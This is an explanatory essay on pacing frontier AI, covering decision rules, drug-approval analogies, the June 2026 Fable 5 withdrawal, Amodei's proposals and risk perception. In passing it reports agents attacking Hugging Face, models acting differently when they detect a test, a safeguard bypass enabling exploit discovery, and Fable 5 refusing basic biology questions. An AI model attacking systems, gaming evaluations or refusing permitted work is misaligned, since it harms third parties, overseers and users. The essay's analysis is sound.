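A regulator who maximises expected value releases the model if the chance of disaster is below about 0.03 percent, holds it back if the chance is above 0.75 percent, and chooses supervised use in between. If she thinks estimates of 0.01 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be correct, she should use their average, about 2.5 percent, and hold the model back. Uncertainty about the probability therefore favours caution here. But she has to guess how much weight each estimate deserves, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose weights that produce it.

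A regulator who guards against the worst case ignores probabilities and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. She holds the model back in every row, since the other two policies could kill everyone. Nobody can mislead her with a false probability, but she would accept 8 million deaths to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of everyone dying. Her choice also depends on which disasters she thinks of. If holding the model back might leave humanity defenceless against a pandemic that kills everyone, all three policies have the same worst case and she cannot use the rule to choose between them.

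The precautionary principle comes from environmental law and has a mild and a strict version. The mild version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Few people would object to that, since anyone who uses expected value already acts on uncertain evidence. The strict version requires the developer to show that a technology is safe. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute took this approach. It called for a pause in the largest AI experiments and said developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

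In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think the letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They are right that people have learned a lot, but three safe years are weak evidence against a small risk of catastrophe. Someone who takes a gamble with a 5 percent chance of ruin, for example, will usually come through unharmed. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

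The main objection to strict precaution is that delay can also cause deaths. Under the precautionary principle, only people who want to build, not those who want to wait, have to show that their choice is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because doing nothing is also dangerous.

Supporters of precaution reply that a regulator who wrongly holds back a cure can change her mind later, but extinction is irreversible. This is a good reason to be stricter with systems that have a plausible route to extinction or permanent loss of control, though not with mammogram readers or self-driving cars. A government still needs the break-even calculation to decide how many deaths to accept for a given reduction in risk.

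The remaining choice is to allow a little, watch what happens and then decide whether to allow more. The supervised use in the table is an example. It would be worth even more if the year of use also showed how dangerous the model was.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists disagree about how fast to adopt a risky technology partly because they assume different things about how people discover its harms. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year if it is safe, but has a 20 percent chance of doing irreversible damage worth 100. Researchers will know next year whether it is safe, even if nobody uses it. Using it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 over the year, so it is better to wait. If people could reverse the damage after losing only 10, the expected value would be +6, and they should start at once.

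Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman analyse a problem like this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns about the danger over time and cannot reverse all of the harm, so adoption should begin slowly. A more productive technology may even need to be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do is also greater. In the example, doubling both the benefits and the damage changes the expected value of starting now from −12 to −24. If the damage stayed at 100, doubling the benefits would reduce the expected loss to 4. For AI, both would plausibly grow, since a model that is better at biology could help terrorists as well as vaccine designers.

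Now suppose researchers can discover the harm only by watching people use the technology. After a year of waiting, the chance of harm is still 20 percent, and a society that keeps waiting for evidence will never get it. It would do better to use the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year, if that is enough to reveal the harm. The expected loss is 1.2, and if the technology proves safe, society gains 10 in every later year. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), finds that more adoption can be right when people learn this way, because wider use reveals harms sooner. His case is stronger when people can reverse adoption.

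The choice therefore depends crucially on whether evidence of harm comes with time or with use. Evidence of everyday harms comes mostly with use. For example, researchers learned how Kenyan clinicians respond to AI's advice by putting the software in clinics. Use is a much worse way to learn about loss of control, because people might not recover from the failure that would settle the question. Small failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, can give warning, and time helps if researchers spend it studying the models they already have.

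Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both from use and with time. In their model, a technology is either good or harmful, and the company developing it knows at least as much about it as the regulator does. The company is too willing to take risks because it gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. It can scale the technology up but never back down. In each period, the regulator sets the limit at how far she would take the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. The company may go slower, and it pays no tax or fine if it stays within the limit. The regulator adjusts the next limit as evidence arrives.

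Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guarantee than the speed limit when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The company is more eager than society to expand, so if even the company holds back, its reason matters at least as much to everyone else. A policy that also taxed the company below the limit could discourage it from expanding when expansion would be good for society. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway.

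The worst case in this proof concerns the company's secrets and motives, not the worst thing the technology could do. The regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is harmful, so even with a speed limit she faces the dispute between people who say 0.4 percent and people who say 16 percent. The model also includes only one company and no foreign rival that ignores the limit. Gan's risk ceiling is similar but ties the pace directly to the monthly danger.

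### The two errors of drug approval

Drug regulators have faced decisions like these for decades. They can err by approving a drug that harms people or by holding back one that would have helped.

Thalidomide is the best-known example of a harmful drug that regulators allowed onto the market. Companies sold it in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, partly for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress tightened the drug laws.

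People rarely notice the opposite error. A child harmed by a drug can be identified, and the parents can testify before Congress. A patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval appears to have died of the disease, and usually nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, even when the delay kills more people.

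The better choice depends on how quickly a regulator can discover and correct a mistake. Suppose a drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10 percent chance of killing 3,000 people a year, and a two-year trial would show which. Waiting for the trial leads to 0.9 × 2 × 1,000 = 1,800 expected deaths. Approving the drug now leads to 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 expected deaths if doctors notice the harm and the regulator withdraws the drug after one year, but 3,000 if this takes ten years. Immediate approval is better if it would take less than six years.

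In 1992, after protests by people with AIDS, the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, but must later confirm that patients benefit. The first protease inhibitors reached people with HIV this way in 1995 and 1996. Combined with older drugs, they helped cut American AIDS deaths by more than half within two years. The FDA also used this route in 2011 to approve Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found in 2019 that Makena did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. Faster approval reduces deaths from waiting but exposes more patients to useless or harmful drugs. It is most worthwhile when the disease is deadly and the confirming trial comes soon.

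Amodei compares AI with drugs, cars and aircraft, and proposes that the government regulate it along the lines of the Federal Aviation Administration. Regulators would test frontier models and could block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. The comparison works well for some dangers, because testers can try thousands of times to get past a model's safeguards against misuse, and a company can give a few hospitals access before everyone else.

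Drug-style approval works less well for general-purpose models as a whole. A drug has a stated use, and doctors can count how many patients recover. People use a general model for software, medical questions, homework and crime, so no single trial can measure whether it does more good than harm. Developers would also replace a model several times during a three-year trial, whereas a drug stays the same. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

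A drug is dangerous mainly to the people who take it, but a model can harm people who have never used it. It can also harm them before it is on sale, as OpenAI's agents did. Drug regulators also rely on being able to correct rare mistakes. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, but doctors notice it later and the regulator acts. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, testers will probably miss that too, but if the extinction happens, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

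The bias towards caution may also disappear for AI. Officials hold back drugs because they fear blame, but after an extinction nobody would be left to blame them. Companies, investors and customers would also be pressing for release.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take a general model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Willison (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved, some of which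 had regained access on 26 June.

ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 was withdrawn because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards that let it discover software flaws and potentially exploit them. The withdrawal was therefore meant to reduce the risk of people misusing the model for cyberattacks, and was unrelated to extinction or the model's own goals.

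How far it lowered that risk is in dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. If so, an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders could not weigh the two accounts.

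The withdrawal did lead to a new safeguard. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it before Anthropic put it into use. The safeguard is an improvement, but Anthropic might have built it while Fable 5 stayed on sale. In that case, the withdrawal's only benefit was the protection it gave until the safeguard was ready.

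Users lost the two models for 19 days. No public figures measure the effect on their work. They could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost only the extra benefit of the new ones. For illustration, suppose 2 million people would each have saved an extra 15 minutes on each of 12 working days. At $50 an hour, the loss would be 2 million × 0.25 × 12 × $50 = $300 million. The withdrawal would have offset that loss if it had removed a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack that did $30 billion of damage.

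The safeguards may have caused a longer-lasting loss. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before. A biologist who cannot get an answer in August loses more from the new filter than from 19 days without the model in June.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the outcome good news but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reports. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* likewise says the approval of frontier models lacks a set process. Drug companies know in advance what evidence the FDA wants and when they can expect an answer. Without such rules, a developer cannot prepare the right tests, and officials can more easily favour one company over another. In the government's defence, it reversed its decision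 within three weeks, so even if the decision was wrong, it did less harm than many mistakes in drug approval.

### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a more orderly system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. He instead proposes a law with five parts, which delay different benefits and address different dangers.

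| Measure | Benefits it delays | Risk it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before each new frontier model's training or internal use | Few, unless an assessment reveals a problem | Accidents inside the company |
| Mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders | The new model's benefits, if release has to wait for the tests | Misuse and failures after release |
| Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees | Almost none | Dangers that a company overlooks or hides |
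| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve later ones | Benefits of later models | AI improving itself faster than people can check |
| Pacing, including power to block training or release | All the benefits of a blocked model while the block lasts | Dangers that outrun a company's safeguards |

The waiting period, the newest idea, would bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a finished model to make its next frontier model more capable. Hospitals and other customers could use the model during that time, so people could keep learning from its use while evaluators studied it. This suits a situation where evidence comes from both use and time. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, so the rule could adapt to new evidence, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

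Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The estimate comes from a model with very uncertain inputs, but it makes a break-even test possible. If medical progress slips by the same amount, the delay would lead to 2.5 to 3.5 million more deaths on Amodei's view of what AI can do for cancer, and about 110,000 to 150,000 with the invented inputs used earlier. To offset these deaths, the rule would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points in the first case and by less than 0.002 in the second. For the rule to break even in the first case, someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent needs to believe only that the delay removes about a hundredth of that risk.

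Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to Amodei. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the short wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Lifland expects that keeping to 14 days throughout would delay the same milestone by about four weeks. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland thinks this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. But the company could move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A delay can therefore lower the risk of theft or sabotage even if it hardly slows AI down. The size of that benefit depends on how serious the issues were, which cannot be judged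 from their number.

Some critics think the plan restricts companies too much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had already rejected an approval system in September. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

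The advantage of liability over approval is that useful products reach people without waiting for a cautious official. Liability works well for a wrong diagnosis or a crashed car, because a victim can sue and the company can pay. It fails for catastrophes, because the damage would be far more than any AI company could pay. At $14.2 million per life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $14.2 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company take the whole loss into account. After extinction there would be no lawsuit. Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, and would not let companies escape lawsuits by showing that they had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this, although he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

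In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead can gain from rules that hold back its rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking such rules. The November plan partly addresses this objection by giving powers to the government and to outside evaluators. But a small company may find the tests and assessments harder to afford than Anthropic would, and customers would then lose some of the benefits of competition.

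Lifland supports the assessments, the tests and the evaluators, but thinks the plan is far too weak. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. His proposal would delay the benefits of all later models, perhaps for many years, to lower the risk that companies build superintelligence before they know how to control it. On Amodei's view of cancer, a five-year pause would lead to about 42 million more deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to prevent as many deaths in expectation. That is a small fraction of the risk Lifland's group expects at full speed, but more than the superforecasters' median estimate of the entire risk.

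## Checking a public claim that benefits outweigh risks, or the reverse

Lifland can defend a long pause with a model, and Amodei can list the dangers a 90-day wait would address, but most people hear only their conclusions, in an interview or a headline. Few work out a break-even reduction before deciding whether they agree. Psychologists have found that people often judge both the benefits and the dangers of a technology by how much they like it.

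### How people judge benefits and risks

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who rated a technology or activity as risky tended to rate it as less beneficial, and that both ratings were linked to their overall opinion of it. In studies of this kind, people typically see vaccines and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and alcohol and food additives as dangerous and not very useful.

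Such ratings could be accurate, since cigarettes do kill people and do little good. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) therefore tested whether changing one judgement would change the other. More than 200 University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated all three again. Depending on their group, students read only that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low.

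The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and its federal inspectors. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained no information about benefits.

This tendency has many exceptions. The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the cases. In those cases, students moved the other rating in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, left it alone 31 percent of the time and moved it the opposite way 23 percent of the time. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment and again found a strong inverse link between the two ratings, but telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it more dangerous.

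Another of Finucane and colleagues' experiments suggests that at least part of the link between ratings of benefit and risk comes from a quick feeling of like or dislike, though the groups were small. The researchers asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and gave half of them about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between an item's two ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it, where −1 would be a perfect inverse link and 0 would be none. Weighing pros and cons takes time, so if the link came only from careful weighing, the time limit should have weakened it. Some of the link could still have an innocent explanation, because a student asked how beneficial nuclear power is to society may have answered how good it is on balance, and it makes sense to raise that rating on learning that the plants are safe.

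### Why this misleads people about AI

Finucane and colleagues point out that risks and benefits generally rise together in the real world, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. AI may also be high in both because the same abilities produce both. Hearing how AI helped a clinician catch a child's heart defect may make someone feel that extinction is less likely, and hearing about agents hacking a company may make them feel that cures are less likely. Neither story is evidence for the conclusion it prompts. If anything, agents that can break into a company unaided show that AI is becoming more capable, which makes cures more likely too.

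The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects both larger gains and greater danger if AI progresses rapidly. A fair comparison must therefore take benefits and risks from the same future. The table shows what happens when they come from different futures. The calculations assume that a year's delay removes a tenth of the panel's estimated risk of catastrophe (2 percent with slow progress, 10 percent with rapid) and that the catastrophe kills 820 million people, the smallest number that fits the panel's definition. The estimates of deaths caused by the delay use the earlier invented inputs in the slow case and Amodei's view of cancer in the rapid case.

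| Benefits assume | Risks assume | Deaths from a year's delay | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Slow progress | 0.37 million | 1.6 million |
| Rapid progress | Rapid progress | 8.4 million | 8.2 million |
| Rapid progress | Slow progress | 8.4 million | 1.6 million |
| Slow progress | Rapid progress | 0.37 million | 8.2 million |

When both columns assume the same progress, the delay either saves more people than it kills or saves about as many as it kills. In the third row it appears to kill five times as many people as it saves, and in the fourth it appears to save 22 times as many as it kills. An executive makes the third row's assumptions when they promise cures for most diseases but dismiss the dangers because today's models still make silly mistakes. A campaigner makes the fourth row's assumptions when they call AI's medical promise hype but also expect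 superintelligence within a few years.

A mixed row can be right if there is a reason for it. For example, dangers might arrive before cures because a cyberattack takes hours and a clinical trial takes years, or most cures might come from narrow systems that pose little danger. But the speaker has to give the reason, and a listener who already likes or dislikes AI may not notice if it is missing.

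### What surveys of experts and the public show

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions, has surveyed the public about AI for years and has also surveyed experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups. Pew's newer surveys, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, cover only the public.

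| Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | AI's effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% positive |
| 1,013 AI experts, published in 2025 | The same | 56% positive |
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | AI's effect on society | 16% positive, 40% negative |
| The same adults | AI's effect on their own lives | 23% positive, 31% negative |
| 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% more excited, 52% more concerned, 37% equally both |

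The experts were also far more positive about AI in daily life, with 47 percent more excited than concerned and 15 percent more concerned than excited, compared with 11 and 51 percent of the public. Yet both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would regulate it too loosely, so people can evidently expect AI to do good and still want rules for it.

How much the experts' optimism should count depends on what they are expert in. McClain and colleagues recruited people living in the United States who had presented or published work at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They know better than most people what AI can do, but technical work such as training an image classifier doesn't teach them how labour markets adjust or how pathogens spread. They also chose to work in AI and earn their living from it. Their greater optimism is what one would expect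 from the psychologists' finding that people who like a technology see more benefit and less risk in it. But the experts may also be more optimistic because they know more, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, but almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share jumped from 38 to 52 percent. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, and with samples of this size a two-point change may be chance. Over roughly the same period Americans became more familiar with the technology but no less worried. The share who had used a chatbot rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in early 2026. The June interviews took place before Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei gave their warnings in September, so they do not measure the effect of those warnings.

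None of these questions concerns pace or superintelligence. A bookkeeper afraid for her job and a student afraid of extinction would both say they are more concerned than excited, but the bookkeeper might want retraining while the student might want a ban. The questions about AI's effect on society cover AI as a whole, while a pause would delay only the added benefit of newer systems. People can also expect good things from AI and still want it to arrive more slowly. Most of Pew's experts expected AI to be good for the country, while more than half of the AI researchers in a different survey in 2026 wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The samples differ, but the two results are compatible.

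A policymaker can therefore use such surveys as evidence of what people value and which risks they would accept, but not of whether AI will cure cancer or escape human control. People's values matter here because nobody can opt out of the largest risks. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64 percent worried that AI would take jobs. This was the most common fear in every state. Teslo thinks these people fear losing their purpose and control over their lives more than their pay, and she points to polls in which Americans prefer a policy of creating good jobs to one of paying people an income. In her view, a cure for cancer would not address that fear, and would not be worth a permanent loss of standing for most people.

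That is an important objection to any comparison that counts only lives and money, but the poll answers don't fully support it. Some of the 64 percent may just be worried about paying the rent. To find out how people weigh cures against such losses, a pollster would have to describe a specific trade-off, such as new cancer drugs arriving six months later in return for a fall in the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 4 percent. Even then, the wording could change the answers a great deal, as it does when researchers ask for probabilities of extinction.

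### Allowing for interest

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained why he had until then said more about AI's risks than its benefits. One reason was that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about all the wonderful benefits, or as if they want to distract people from the downsides. Two years later, he was promising investors such benefits while his company sold shares to the public.

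Teslo writes that technology leaders, alarmed by opposition to data centres, decided they had a "PR problem" and settled on curing cancer as their best argument. The Argument observes that AI's defenders tend to talk about science when they have to justify the technology to the public. Speakers who want to persuade will choose the most attractive benefit, whatever its share of the total. That is a reason to ask how much of what a slowdown would delay is medicine, though it does not make cures less likely.

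Critics accuse people who warn about AI of self-interest too. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, Messer (2026) denies that AI will end humanity and writes that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. A claim about AI's benefits or risks can still be true when the person making it has something to gain.

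A speaker's stake in a claim matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI will cure most cancers within ten years, and a chief executive who is raising money says that it will. If executives in that position would say so nine times out of ten when it is true and eight times out of ten when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of 9/8, and the reader's estimate should rise only to 22 percent. If the speaker is instead a cancer specialist with nothing to sell, who would say so three times out of ten when it is true and one time out of ten when it is false, the odds triple, and the estimate should rise to 43 percent.

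The calculation applies to the executive's word, not to any evidence the executive produces. If a company publishes trial results, readers can examine the number of patients, the comparison group and the confidence interval, so the company's motives matter much less. Insilico Medicine wants rentosertib to succeed, but the improvement patients showed over 12 weeks is still a measurement. Because the company has an interest in the outcome, readers have reason to check whether it also reported any disappointing results.

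The main problem with claims from firms that sell AI services is often what they omit. A company whose software writes up doctors' notes may argue against a pause on frontier models by quoting accurate figures for the time doctors save. It has no reason to mention that hospitals would keep the software during the pause, so the listener has to ask whether the pause would affect it.

Campaign groups also have interests, though their financial interests are usually much smaller. Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence. A group that exists to stop a danger would lose its purpose, and perhaps its donors, if the danger turned out to be small. Strong conviction can also lead people to choose convenient facts, even when no money is involved. As with companies, the remedy is to judge each claim on its evidence. Regardless of who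 makes them, Javorsky's point about the length of cancer trials holds, and her figure for the growth of medical knowledge is weak evidence.

### Emma Pierson's essay as an example

On 21 June 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by Emma Pierson, an AI professor who learned at 20 that she had inherited a mutation that puts her at high risk of cancer. A quarter of women who carry it develop breast cancer by 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Pierson is 35, and her mother had the disease at 45. She also knows Amodei, the leading advocate of the opposite view. They met around the time she learned of her mutation, when he was researching early tests for cancer. He became her mentor and warned her about companies that exaggerated what their tests could do.

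Pierson nevertheless wants AI to slow down. She writes that if curing cancer were the only result of more powerful systems, she would cheer for them. But she doubts that they will cure it soon, and is certainly not confident "enough to bet my life on it". According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she thinks their other effects, including those on jobs, inequality, surveillance and warfare, are arriving faster than society can handle, and she would accept a longer wait for medical advances to give people time to deal with them.

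Her stake in the matter is good evidence that she means what she says, but not that she is right about how fast cures will come, so her argument needs the same checks as Amodei's.

The first difficulty is identifying which decision the claim is meant to support. Pierson hopes for delays and writes that part of her wants GPT-6 to disappoint, but a hope is not a measure that anyone could adopt. Her main example, the release of Fable 5 in June, is a better argument for testing before release than for a general slowdown. Anthropic at first made the model refuse most basic questions about biology because it feared that people would use it to make biological weapons. Pierson points out that this left it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. The government's order and the model's withdrawal followed within days. Clear rules for testing before release might have prevented much of this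 confusion, even if companies had gone on improving their models at full speed.

The usual case for speed is weaker if a company has to block a model's answers on biology because it cannot yet tell a cancer researcher from a terrorist. Releasing that model early would do little for medicine, and research on safeguards may bring medical benefits sooner than a stronger model would.

Pierson argues that medicine has barely used the AI it already has, which would make the marginal benefit of newer systems small. But another of her observations suggests the benefit could be larger. Her doctoral students used to write the code to analyse medical data themselves. Now they describe their ideas in plain English and AI does the rest, and one of them recently made a medical discovery with its help. A few years of progress in general models made this possible, so the next few years might also be worth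 more to her students than she allows.

The evidence on both sides consists largely of forecasts. Amodei predicts that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent. Pierson points to slow trials, scarce data, and a survey she advised in which most AI experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Slower progress would postpone the dangers of superintelligence as well as the cures, so it would be a mistake to pair small benefits with the largest risks. Pierson avoids this because the harms she cites, mass surveillance and lost jobs, don't require superintelligence. Her essay is weaker on how likely these harms are and how much a delay would reduce them. The trouble over Fable 5 shows that institutions were unprepared, but not how much harm would have followed.

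Her conclusion also assumes, without defending the point, that governments would use the extra time. If Congress spent an additional year deadlocked, patients would wait longer for new treatments and workers would be no better prepared.

The other is that her willingness to wait says something about what other patients should accept. Suppose new treatments are about to arrive, would prevent 30 percent of cancer deaths, and would come three months later for each year of delay in AI. The average person's chance of dying of cancer in a given year is about 0.12 percent, so a year's delay adds 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.009 percentage points, to that person's risk of death. For someone with an inherited risk of 0.5 percent a year, it adds about 0.04 points. For a patient with advanced cancer and a 40 percent chance of dying within the year, it adds 3 points. The first two people should welcome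 the delay if it makes them even slightly safer from AI. The third would need a reduction in danger more than 300 times as large as the average person would. (The risk of 0.5 percent is invented, and Pierson's own may be higher or lower.)

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, takes the opposite side. In a 2023 manifesto, he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Cases like the patient with advanced cancer give this argument its force. But Andreessen names no particular measure, and does not estimate how many deaths AI would prevent or how long a delay in AI would hold back treatment. He also assumes that failing to develop a cure is as bad as killing, which would apply equally to every investor who funds a chat app instead of a malaria vaccine.

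Someone who accepts that assumption still has to count any deaths AI would cause. If stopping a technology that would have saved people is murder, so is releasing one that kills them, so the comparison depends on how many people would die in each case. Pierson and Andreessen could both improve their arguments by choosing one policy, such as a one-year halt to training larger models, and estimating how many lives it would save and lose.

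### Questions to ask of any such claim

| Question | Sign that the claim has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Which measure is the claim about? | The speaker defends or attacks "AI" or "progress" in general |
| Which benefits would the measure delay? | The examples come from systems that people would keep |
| What would happen without it? | The speaker assumes no other safeguards, or no other medical progress |
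| How long would patients wait? | The speaker counts every cancer death during the delay as preventable |
| Do the benefits and risks assume equally capable AI? | The cures come from superintelligence and the dangers from today's chatbots, or the reverse |
| What event does the risk figure describe, and by when? | The speaker gives a percentage for "doom" without a definition or a date |
| Which parts can others check? | The case rests on the word of someone who profits if people believe it |
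| Who gains, who bears the risk and who decides? | The speaker's own willingness to wait or to gamble stands in for everyone's |
| Does the conclusion survive the other side's figures? | The speaker gives one estimate and no range |
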